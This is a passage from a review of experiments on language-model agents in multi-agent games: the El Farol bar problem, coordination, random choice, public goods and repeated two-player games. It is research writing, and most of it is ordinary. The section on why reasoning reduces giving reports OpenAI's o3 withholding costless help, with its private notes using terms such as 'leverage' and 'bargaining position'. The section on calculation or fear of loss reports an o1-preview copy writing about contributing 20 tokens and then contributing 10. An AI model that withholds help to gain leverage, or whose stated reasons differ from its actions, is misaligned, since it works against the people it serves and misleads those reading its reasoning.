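The names are a little misleading, since the opportunistic agents went far more often than the aggressive ones. The paper calls the types "tribes", but the agents could not form groups because they could not talk or identify one another. K-means would have returned three types even if the agents had varied smoothly from one extreme to the other. The separation between the types was moderate, at 0.458 on a measure with a maximum of 1.

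The percentages depend heavily on the personalities that the researchers assigned. Of the agents prompted to be optimistic, 73% ended up opportunistic, as did 74% of those prompted to expect patterns to continue. Of the agents told that they were cautious and preferred to stay home when in doubt, 58% ended up conservative. The 24.7% therefore does not estimate how often language models are cautious without an assigned personality. Agents with no assigned personality were most often aggressive (43%), the type that found room most reliably.

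Even the conservative agents may not have been playing cautiously. They found the supply overloaded on about nine out of ten visits, so it was probably also overloaded on many of the nights they stayed home, which made staying home the winning choice on those nights. Mori and Johnson count the agents' long streaks without a unit as a failure because a real machine would have gone without power, but some of these agents may have been doing well by the payoffs in the prompt.

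The effect of personality is clearest in groups of three agents with the same personality, when there was room for only one agent. Three optimists overloaded the supply in 89% of rounds, three trend-followers in 81%, and three contrarians in 70%. Three cautious agents did so in 25%, about the same as random players who each go a third of the time. Across these groups, which all used the larger models, a two-sentence personality description made a bigger difference than the reported gap between small and large models.

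### A bar that agents walk into

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) dropped the payoffs. They placed 20 copies of GPT-4o at random on a 50-by-50 grid with a 10-by-10 bar in the middle. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent moved one square or stayed put, sent a short message to any agents within a distance of five, and wrote itself a short memory for the next step. Agents inside the bar could not exchange messages with agents outside.

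The prompt described only the grid, the bar and the agent's own position. It gave the agents no goal and did not mention a crowding limit. Agents in the bar also learned whether it was comfortable or too crowded. It became too crowded once 12 of the 20 agents (60%) were inside.

Most of the agents went to the bar, and in all ten runs attendance rose to the crowding threshold and then settled slightly above it, so the bar was usually a little too crowded. Takata and colleagues compare this to people who settle for a result that is good enough. But the agents had no reason to optimise, since the only effect of crowding was that their next prompt left out the word "comfortable".

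The agents responded to crowding. Those inside stayed put in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Those who moved in a crowded bar tended to head outwards, and agents who had been inside longer before the crowding began were less likely to leave. Outside, agents stayed put in 39.0% of steps when the bar was comfortable and 81.2% when it was crowded, which the paper interprets as waiting for room. This interpretation is less certain because agents outside could not see whether the bar was crowded. Every run also began with an empty bar and agents walking towards it, so some of the difference may come from comparing early steps with later ones.

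Talking to each other sometimes led agents to enter the bar and sometimes helped them leave. Agents on their way to the bar invited others to join them, and groups often gathered outside before going in. In one run, an agent repeatedly left the crowded bar and announced that it was making space. In another, with different starting positions, several groups discussed the crowding and left together, so that those who remained were comfortable.

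The researchers then replaced the word "bar" with "library" and left everything else the same. Agents went in individually instead of gathering outside first, and the word "together", prominent in the messages about the bar, largely disappeared. This comparison covers how the agents arrived, not how many ended up inside, but it shows that GPT-4o was drawing on what it had learned about bars and libraries as well as on the rules in the prompt. Experiments that use the word "bar" may therefore measure some of the model's associations with bars in addition to its strategy.

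Takata and colleagues contrast their sociable agents with the isolated, risk-averse ones in GAMA-Bench. Part of the difference comes from the choice of model, because GPT-4o went to the bar much more often than GPT-4 Turbo even within GAMA-Bench.

### An empty bar in the pilot runs

The stay-at-home result did reappear in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026). Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, played for twenty rounds. In short pilot runs, the researchers saw what they call a "home-herding collapse", so they set the capacity at 70% and rewrote the prompt to make going to the bar the attractive choice. The final prompt tells players that going is "usually the better choice" and that they should stay home only when they expect too many others to go.

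In this version, a player gets 10 in an uncrowded bar, −2 in a crowded one and 1 at home. On average, going is better than staying home if the chance of finding room is above 25%, compared with 50% in GAMA-Bench. With these payoffs and the new wording, attendance rose and fell instead of collapsing.

The groups still played poorly. Ilami and Heydari score each group by adding up all ten players' payoffs over the game, counting each round 5% less than the one before. A group that always stayed home would score about 128, and a group that always sent exactly six players would score about 821. The actual groups averaged 192 when each player saw only its own history and the total attendance. When players could also see each other's past choices, the average fell to 125, slightly below the score for always staying home.

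### What accounts for the difference

The table sets the designs side by side, with GPT-4 Turbo standing for GAMA-Bench.

| Experiment | Payoff for staying home | Who learned about crowding | Talk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Always 5 | Only players who went | No | Bar mostly empty |
| Mori and Johnson | +1 if the supply is overloaded, −1 if not | Everyone | No | Overloaded in 54% to 73% of rounds with four agents |
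| Takata and colleagues | None stated | Only agents inside | Yes | Slightly too crowded |
| Ilami and Heydari, final version | Always 1 | Everyone | No | Attendance swings |

If conservative play means choosing the sure payoff, only the experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Ilami and Heydari could produce it, because only they paid a fixed amount for staying home. GPT-4 Turbo's nearly empty bar is an example of conservative play, and Ilami and Heydari's pilot runs most likely are too. The cautious agents in Mori and Johnson's study stayed home because the prompt told them to. Most of the other agents in that study overcrowded the supply, and Takata and colleagues' agents did so mildly.

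Visible attendance could explain the difference, since it lets players who stay home learn that the bar is empty. Mori and Johnson showed everyone the attendance, and their agents went often. But Ilami and Heydari also announced the attendance to everyone in their final version. If they did the same in their pilots, seeing an empty bar was not enough to get the Qwen players to go, and the prompt or the capacity had to change as well.

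The effects of letting agents talk and of mixing models are harder to assess. Only Takata and colleagues allowed talk, and they also removed the payoffs. Mori and Johnson used models from three companies, which might make the agents less alike, but they report results only for the small and large models as groups. The payoff for staying home seems the most important difference, because it changes what a sensible player should do, but no experiment has varied it alone.

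People do better than most of these groups, though not perfectly. *The Coordination Gap* (2026), a paper on taking turns in repeated games, describes experiments in which people chose whether to enter a market with limited room. Total entry came close to the efficient level even though individual choices were hard to predict. Mori and Johnson cite other experiments in which human players swung back and forth and often reached extremes.

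### Why copies of one model find the game hard

In the first round, ten copies of a model receive the same prompt, so each has the same probability of answering "go". If that probability is close to 0 or 1, they nearly all make the same choice. If all ten go, they all find the bar crowded, so their prompts for the second round are again identical, and they may all decide to stay home. If the players can see attendance, they all learn that the bar was empty and may all go again.

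Better reasoning doesn't solve this problem. A copy that concludes it should go can infer that the other nine have concluded the same and that it should therefore stay home, but the other nine can make that inference too.

The effect on attendance can be calculated. If *N* players each go with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two players' choices is *ρ*, the variance of attendance is

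*N* · *p* · (1 − *p*) · [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

If ten players each go 60% of the time, average attendance is six regardless of how correlated their choices are. If they choose independently, *ρ* is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.5 players, so attendance is usually between four and eight. If they always choose alike, *ρ* is 1 and the standard deviation is 4.9. The bar then has ten people on 60% of nights and nobody on the rest, so it is always overcrowded or empty even though average attendance is ideal.

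Mori and Johnson give this formula and suggest that correlated reasoning caused the overloads they observed, but their measurements don't support this explanation well. For the groups of three with matching personalities, they calculated a measure of independence that equals 3 when the agents' choices are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. These groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98, and a group of coin-flippers scored 2.80, so the language models' choices were, if anything, less correlated than the coin flips.

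A simpler explanation is that the agents went too often. Three players who each independently go 80% of the time overload a supply with room for one in about 90% of rounds, roughly the rate for the three optimists. Some agents may have chosen to go every time. In some runs the researchers flipped 15% of the agents' choices at random, so an agent that always chose to go would have gone in 85% of rounds, close to the opportunistic agents' average of 84.5%. These random flips also make choices look more independent than the models' own decisions were. Players who always go cause crowding by acting alike, but correlation cannot detect this similarity because it measures only whether their choices vary together.

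Ilami and Heydari's results fit the account of identical copies better. Their players tended to avoid whatever they saw others choosing, which is sensible for one player. But if all ten see the same past choices and react this way, they move together. This may be why the groups did worse when players saw more of the others' choices.

To avoid all making the same choice, the players can settle into different roles, with some always going and others always staying home, but something has to make them different first. In Takata and colleagues' simulation, the copies started in different places, met different neighbours and accumulated different memories. Alternatively, each player can make a truly random choice, with a suitable probability of going.

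### When thinking alike helps

Thinking alike helps when players win by making the same choice. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a blog post, describes a game in which five reasoning models from different companies (GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) tried to match one another's answers to 75 prompts. A model earned one point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer, up to four points per prompt.

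All five models answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10. More surprisingly, all five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 1.84 points per prompt, and Gemini did worst, with 1.64. Across all prompts and pairs of models, two models agreed about 43% of the time. Some failures were odd, such as Grok answering "Grok" when asked to name an AI model.

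One commenter objected that the models may simply share habits from similar training data, without thinking about one another. The post's author replied with an extract from Claude's reasoning, in which it tries to predict what other models would choose. Both explanations could be true, and asking the same questions without mentioning a matching game would help to separate them. The author agrees that this baseline is missing. The distinction matters little in the bar game, because players who shared either a habit or a prediction would all go to the same place.

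Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, compared games in which players must match with games in which they must choose differently. They told each of thirteen models that it was playing one round against copies of itself, without communication. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, and 0 is what the players would get in the worst equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. Most models scored above 0 in the matching games. In the other games, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, so their copies usually made the same choice.

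Two commercial models did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that required different choices, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also did well. Their success probably depends on a detail of the set-up that distinguishes the copies. If two copies of a model receive exactly the same prompt and choose independently between two options, they will make the same choice at least half the time. But Sinishaw and colleagues describe the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and these labels, or the players' different positions in the payoff table, would let a model follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". That would still be an achievement, because the smaller models had the same information and failed to use it.

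This may not work with ten players at a bar. The researchers also tested teams of four to six agents sharing a resource that lost value as more of them used it. They left out the two commercial models because of cost. With two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5, while most of the other small models scored below 0. With three options, even DeepSeek and Gemma scored slightly below 0.

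### Can a model choose at random?

Language models produce text by drawing each word, or part of a word, from a probability distribution, so they can make random choices in the requested proportions only if those probabilities are right. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and found that current models did not produce the requested proportions.

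Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran a larger test of this kind on six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Foster instructed each model to choose one of two letters with a given probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other with the remaining probability. There was no opponent or payoff, so the model had no strategy to work out.

When the two probabilities were unequal, the models nearly always chose the more likely letter. With reasoning switched on, Claude and Gemini did so every time, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in only 6 of 960 answers, compared with about 166 if it had followed the instructions. Foster could also test three of the models without reasoning. For one of these, Qwen3.8, reasoning doubled the average error, from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. Another, Nemotron, should have chosen the less likely letter about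 666 times in 3,840 answers, but it did so 1,450 times when it answered immediately and only 46 times when it reasoned first. Raising the temperature did not bring any of the three to the right proportions.

Foster also let the models see their own earlier choices, as players in a repeated game usually can. At 50%, most of them switched letters almost every time, which gives the right proportion but a predictable sequence. Ten copies that alternated like this could all go to the bar on the same nights. At one third, Gemma 4 was filling a quota. It chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences of ten, when random choice would produce about 12 such sequences.

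A model can work out the right strategy and still fail to play it. Foster also had the models play a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. He read a sample of their reasoning, and in all 16 answers from Gemma 4, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single choice. In one, it wrote that it should be flipping a coin, but picked an option anyway because it had to pick one. In the version with equal prizes, where both options were equally good at equilibrium, the models almost always chose the one listed first in the prompt.

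That habit would be disastrous at the bar. In the equilibrium where each of the ten players goes 61% of the time, each is indifferent between going and staying home, so copies that break ties the same way will all do the same thing. Copies that try to follow the probabilities may do no better. If each decides to go with probability 61% and then picks the likelier option, all ten go and the bar is overcrowded every night. If each decides on 40%, roughly the best rate for a group that cannot coordinate, nobody ever goes. The players would look reckless in the first case and extremely cautious in the second, although the only difference is whether the intended probability was above or below one half. Foster didn't test the bar game or GPT-4 Turbo, so this is only a possible explanation for the empty bar in GAMA-Bench.

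Giving the models a tool that returns a random number largely fixed the problem when the prompt stated the probability. Their average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what chance alone would produce. The tool helped less reliably in matching pennies, because the models could decide whether to use it. Once the prizes were unequal, Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of its decisions. For shared supplies, Mori and Johnson recommend that the language model set the probability and ordinary software make the draw. The model would still have to choose a suitable probability, and a selfish player would choose a higher one than the group would want.

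## Public goods games with reasoning models

In a single round of the public goods game, keeping a token earns a player more than contributing it, whatever the others choose. A model therefore doesn't have to guess what the other players will do, as it does in the bar game, and can find the best choice by working through the payoffs. Reasoning models should do this more often than conventional ones because they are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In most comparisons so far, reasoning models have contributed less, but the exceptions suggest that reasoning is only part of the cause.

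### One round with three strangers

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from an experiment with people by Rand, Greene and Nowak. They found that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to contribute, and concluded that people may give by intuition and hold back after reflection. Other researchers dispute that conclusion. Li and Shirado wanted to know whether language models show the same pattern.

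In their game, each of four players has 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them. The contributions double and the four players split the total equally, so the marginal per capita return is 0.5 and a player always ends up with 50 fewer points by contributing than by keeping. The prompt explained the rules but stated no goal, and described everything else, such as "trust level" and future interaction, as uncertain.

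GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado then had it list a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing. It contributed less than 40% of the time with five or six steps, and 33% of the time with fifteen. In one five-step trial, it clarified its objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compared them, and then considered uncertainty and its self-interest. GPT-3.5's contributions in GAMA-Bench also fell, but by less, when Huang and colleagues told it to think step by step.

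In a second test, Li and Shirado showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. Contributions fell by 57.7%, to about 41%. This is weaker evidence, since a request to answer again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. GPT-4o had nearly always contributed at first, so almost any change would reduce giving. Repeating the test on a model that starts by keeping its points would show whether the request alone causes the change.

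Li and Shirado also compared four conventional models with reasoning models from the same developers. Besides the public goods game, they used a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

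| Conventional model → reasoning model | Contributed in the public goods game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average gift in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41 → 32 |

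All twelve comparisons show a drop, but its size varies widely. Results were less uniform in three further games, where a player could give up points to punish unfairness. After one player had taken points from another, GPT-4o punished the taker in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. In the same game, however, DeepSeek R1 and Claude with thinking switched on punished more often than their conventional counterparts.

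Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them that there would be more than one round. Groups of four GPT-4o players contributed almost all the time and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players contributed about 20% of the time and earned 740. These figures appear to be each group's total gain over keeping everything, which could be at most 4,000. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o gave less as the rounds went on and o1 gave more, and the group's contributions ended below 50%. The o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in the same group, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

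### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

People often keep contributions up by punishing free-riders. In an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, participants chose each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Many avoided the first group initially, but nearly everyone eventually joined it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this game for language models.

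Seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds. Each round, every copy picks one of the two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it among the group's members. Every player also has a second set of 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group can spend on one another. A reward costs 1 token and gives the recipient 1, while a punishment costs 1 and takes away 3. Players keep what they don't spend. They see what everyone did in the last five rounds but cannot talk, and the labels that identify the others change each round, so a player can't reward or punish a particular player for what they did in an earlier round.

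With all seven players in one group, a player gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes, so contributing all 20 leaves it 15.4 tokens worse off than contributing nothing. Sanctions can reverse this, because a free-rider loses 18 tokens if the other six members each spend one token on punishing it. But each punisher spends its own token, while the whole group benefits if the free-rider then contributes more. Each player gets 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

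Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each model five times, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, which they ran only once because of the cost. The seven copies in a game react to one another, so five runs are closer to five observations than to thirty-five. The last five models in the table are the reasoning models, all from OpenAI.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
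|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not given | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
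| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every conventional model gave more than every reasoning model. But the phrase "become free-riders" in the paper's subtitle fits only some of the reasoning models. The o1 models gave five tokens or fewer in more than half of their decisions, while o3-mini at its low and medium settings rarely did so and usually gave about half its tokens.

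Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four types by how their contributions changed over the fifteen rounds. The conventional models were "increasingly cooperative". In one run, a copy of Llama gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and all 20 in the sixth. Only o1-mini was "increasingly defecting". Its contributions fell towards zero as its copies left the sanctioning group. o3-mini showed "no change" at its low and medium settings. The two models with a single run each, o1-preview and o3-mini at high, were "unstable", moving back and forth between giving and free-riding. With so few models per type, these labels mostly describe individual models.

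People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas all nine models did the opposite. This difference affects payoffs, because a reward only moves a token from one player to another, while a punishment destroys four: the one spent and the three taken away. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total. The average payoff per round should therefore be

40 + 0.6*c* − 4*p*,

where *c* is the average contribution and *p* the average number of punishment tokens each player hands out. GPT-4o hardly ever punished, and the formula gives 48.2 for it, almost exactly what it earned. For o3-mini at high it would give 47.5 without punishment, but the copies averaged 37.0, which implies about 2.6 punishment tokens per player per round. They contributed more than half their tokens and still ended up poorer than if nobody had contributed.

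Contributions are a poor guide to how well a group does in this game. GPT-4o-mini earned less than o3-mini at low reasoning effort despite contributing over five tokens more per round, although the paper describes the conventional models as consistently ahead in both payoffs and contributions.

The researchers also varied the rules for Llama and o1-mini, with one run for each variation. Llama gave between 18.7 and 18.8 tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5. o1-mini gave 4.0, 5.4 and 1.4 tokens, so it gave the least when contributions benefited the group most. This could be chance, but it gives no sign that the benefit to others increased o1-mini's contributions. When the game was described as a community project, o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 46% of its decisions, compared with 69% without that description.

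### Why reasoning might reduce giving

The simplest explanation is that a model gives by default, perhaps because developers have trained it to behave in ways that people approve of, but keeps its tokens if it writes out the payoffs before answering. The payoffs show that keeping them earns more whatever the others do. The experiment with GPT-4o supports this explanation well, since only the number of reasoning steps changed between conditions.

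The models' own justifications also fit this pattern. An o1-mini copy in the group without sanctions wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". A Llama copy in the sanctioning group wrote that giving all 20 would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". The claim about its own payoff is wrong unless contributing brings rewards or prevents punishments, because each token contributed returns only 0.23 to the contributor. The Llama copy mentioned rewards as a further benefit, but its reasoning apparently treated contributing as profitable even without them. Some of the generosity of conventional models may therefore come from misjudging which choice maximizes their own payoff.

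The dictator game doesn't fit this explanation. Its dominant choice is obvious, since a player loses every point it gives away, yet all four reasoning models gave less than the conventional ones. Reasoning must have changed something besides how well the models worked out the payoffs, possibly how they interpreted the task. Neither paper's prompts stated a goal, so a model that answers at once may respond as it would to a question about sharing, while one that first clarifies its objective may conclude that it should collect points. Researchers could test this by stating a goal in every prompt and making it the highest group total in half of them.

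Li and Shirado offer a more speculative reason. They trace reasoning techniques back to programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and suggest that reasoning models may have inherited this competitive outlook. They have no direct evidence for this, but *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found something resembling it when agents could help each other at no cost to themselves. OpenAI's o3 still withheld help, which a concern about costs can't explain, and its private notes across the runs contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position". The paper also warns against reading every failure to cooperate as strategy, since GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever mentioned withholding and did badly because it handled the task poorly.

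Differences in training are the main rival explanation. GPT-4o and o1 are separate products, and o1 may differ from GPT-4o in its training data or alignment training as well as in its reasoning. Li and Shirado assume that models from one family share most of their foundations because the developers released them close together. Comparisons within a single model avoid this problem, and there are three of them here:

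- GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials without reasoning steps and 33% with fifteen.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99% of trials with thinking switched off and 93% with it on.
- o3-mini gave 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens at its low, medium and high settings, so its contributions rose with more reasoning. The last figure comes from a single run.

If reasoning alone caused free-riding, Claude's behavior should have changed much more than it did. Claude could presumably calculate that it would lose 50 points by contributing, but it usually contributed. A model's alignment training may determine whether it acts on this calculation, although neither paper tests this.

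Affonso's results for newer pairs of models are also mixed, with the effect of thinking on cooperation varying by developer. Across his games, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about as much with thinking as without it, and DeepSeek R1 cooperated more than V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found.

DeepSeek V3 is a conventional model, yet it kept its points in 77% of Li and Shirado's public goods trials and 97% of their prisoner's dilemmas. Li and Shirado let models answer freely outside the step-by-step test, so V3 may have worked through the payoffs without being asked. But it gave 14.3 of its 20 tokens in the game with sanctions, where the answer format required every model to write out its reasoning with its choice. Short written reasoning evidently doesn't make conventional models free-ride when the game is repeated and contributors can earn rewards.

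### Strategies for groups of up to 256

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups without asking a model for every move. They had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn the description into a short program, which played all twenty rounds. Half of the prompts asked for a "collective" strategy and half for an "exploitative" one, without defining either word. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek R1 and two non-reasoning models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Most of them produced 512 programs of each kind.

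The programs played three games. In the first, a public goods game with a multiplier of 2, each player gave either one token or none. In the second, everyone received 2 if at least half the players gave up a token, so the group did best when exactly half did. In the third, a fishery game, each player took either a small or a large catch from a shared stock. If everyone took the small catch, the stock recovered fully each round and each player collected 40 over the game. If everyone took the large catch, each player got 4 in the first round and no fish were left for later rounds.

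When every program in a public goods group was exploitative, Claude's programs earned the lowest possible total because none of them contributed. DeepSeek R1's programs still did well because its exploitative strategies would often cooperate. R1 never contributed in Li and Shirado's one-round game. The two results don't conflict, since a selfish player has more reason to contribute when others might respond in the nineteen remaining rounds. R1's strategies also changed more than any other model's when Willis and colleagues reworded the prompt, so their good results may depend on the wording.

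In the fishery, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result unless most of the programs were collective, while Llama and Mistral did better. Willis and colleagues note that this agrees with the findings of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. The result is weak evidence that reasoning harms groups, because R1 is also a reasoning model and was the most robust of the six in the public goods game.

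The paper's summary claims more broadly that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group when agents put individual gain first. However, the models compared differ in size, developer and reasoning as well as age, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age. It also partly measures how closely models follow instructions. Mistral's programs behaved almost identically whether the prompt asked for collective or exploitative strategies, so its groups did comparatively well under exploitative instructions mainly because the model had not followed them. Claude followed both instructions closely, and it was the only model to reach the best possible result in the fishery at every group size when all strategies were collective. A later version of the paper, which includes newer Gemini and GPT models, drops the claim about newer models.

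The effect of group size is better supported. In the public goods game, the marginal per capita return is 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. A player who gives a token loses 0.5 in the small group and 0.97 in the large one, and for each unit a player loses, the others together gain 3 units in the small group and about 2 in the large one. Some failures had more to do with coordination. In the game that needed half the players to contribute, GPT-5 Mini did very badly in groups of 16 or more, partly because some of its programs followed a rota that the prompt had ruled out, such as having even-numbered players contribute in even rounds. The other programs didn't include the rota, and the programs that followed it then punished them by no longer contributing.

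Willis and colleagues also simulated what might happen if people copied whichever assistant earned the most. They started with 512 users spread evenly over the models and the two attitudes, and in each generation most users switched to more successful combinations. In the public goods game, exploitative Claude was the most common combination at the end of all 100 simulations, both with groups of four and with groups of 64. The users captured 20% of the possible gains from cooperation in the small groups and 12% in the large ones. In the fishery, they captured 73% in the small groups and 5% in the large ones.

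Collective strategies won only in the fishery with groups of four. At the start, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only collective players, and such groups earn so much that others copy them. A random group of 64 almost never contains only collective players. The simulation assumes that users can see one another's earnings and have no loyalty to a product, so it shows a possible pressure on developers and users rather than a forecast.

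### Calculation or fear of loss

The low contributions that Huang and colleagues attribute to risk aversion could equally have come from selfish calculation, and the same ambiguity applies to the reasoning models. The dictator game helps a little to separate the two explanations, because a dictator's payoff is certain and fear of an uncertain outcome can't explain why reasoning models gave less there. Li and Shirado also found that o1 became somewhat more willing to contribute in the public goods game when everyone started with more points, even though contributing then meant giving up more of them, which doesn't fit fear of loss as an explanation. In the game with sanctions, however, the share that o1-mini contributed fell from about half of a 10-token endowment to 15% of a 40-token one, in single runs.

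Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the written reason that each player gave for each decision. When deciding how much to contribute, the "increasingly defecting" type, which gave the least, mentioned avoiding risk, complexity or punishment in only 6% of cases, compared with 26% for the cooperative models and about 68% for the other two types. It mentioned free-riding as a reason in 28% of cases.

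The defecting models cited risk earlier, when choosing a group, in 55% of cases, compared with 12% for the cooperative models. One o1-mini copy joined the sanctioning group in the first round, gave 10 tokens, was punished anyway and finished the round with about −11. It then moved to the other group and contributed nothing. It seems to have left the sanctioning group partly out of caution, then kept its contributions at zero out of calculation. Its average contribution reflects both motives and cannot show how much each mattered.

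Caution can also raise contributions. A copy of o3-mini at its medium setting gave exactly 10 tokens, half of what it had, in all fifteen rounds, and in one round it explained that this "minimizes any risk of triggering sanctions". An o1-preview copy also gave a cautious reason for its choice, but it left the sanctioning group and stopped contributing because this would "guarantee a stable payoff of 40 tokens".

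Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could study only the justification that accompanied each choice, not the reasoning that led to it, because OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of its o1 and o3 models. One copy of o1-preview wrote about contributing 20 tokens and then contributed 10. The paper's classification of the justifications also has errors. For the defecting type's contributions, it lists risk aversion at 21% within a category that totals 6%. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) examined the full chain of thought of one model, GLM 5.3, and found that most of the differences in its behaviour came from responses that mentioned the relevant reason, such as reputation. For closed models, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, which varied less.

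A more direct test is to make giving the more profitable choice. A player that calculates its payoff should then give, while one that simply dislikes parting with tokens should not. The game with sanctions unintentionally creates this situation when a player is alone in its group, because each token then returns 1.6. In round 14, one o1-preview copy calculated that 20 tokens would become 32 and planned to contribute everything, though it also wrongly claimed that this was best whatever the others did, which stops being true as soon as a second player joins. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) deliberately tested a "harmony game", in which cooperating is in each player's own interest. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, all reasoning models, cooperated every time, though with only one run per model in each condition. The conventional models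 did not always cooperate, so some of them were probably not following the payoffs.

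## Twenty-five models across 38 games

The experiments so far covered only a few games each, so they can't show whether a model that gives freely to a common pot also cooperates, or plays safe, in other games. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. He took his prompt format from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), a study of two-player games with older models.

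### GPT-4 in games for two

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play 1,224 two-player games of ten rounds each, with two options per player. A model's score was its points divided by what it would have earned if both players had always done what was best for that model. GPT-4 scored 0.87 in prisoner's dilemmas and 0.80 in the family of games that includes the battle of the sexes. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models do well where self-interest is enough and worse where they have to coordinate.

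In the battle of the sexes, two players want to do the same thing but have different favourites. A player gets 10 if both choose its favourite, 7 if both choose the other's, and 0 if they choose differently. Players who take turns perfectly would average 8.5 each, a score of only 0.85.

GPT-4's play against a partner programmed to take turns is better evidence of a coordination problem. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched in only half the rounds and it earned 50 points, compared with the 85 it would have earned by following the partner's pattern. It could predict the partner's next move correctly from the fifth round on, but did not act on this. It began to take turns when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before each choice. This also improved coordination in games with human players.

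In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0. When a programmed partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

This play was only partly selfish, although Akata and colleagues describe it as unforgiving and selfish. With a partner that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, although defecting throughout would have earned 100. It also cooperated with a copy of itself in every round, including the last. When it was told in the prompt that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it behaved selfishly and defected in every round.

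### How Affonso set up the games

Affonso's ten cooperation games are four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a diner's dilemma, the bar game and a game about harvesting a shared resource. The other 28 include coordination games, auctions and bargaining. Most of the games last ten rounds, but the bar game lasts twenty. The prompt gives the rules, the number of rounds and everything that has happened so far. Neutral letters such as J and F stand for the options, and the program reassigns them at random so that a model can't favour an option because of its name.

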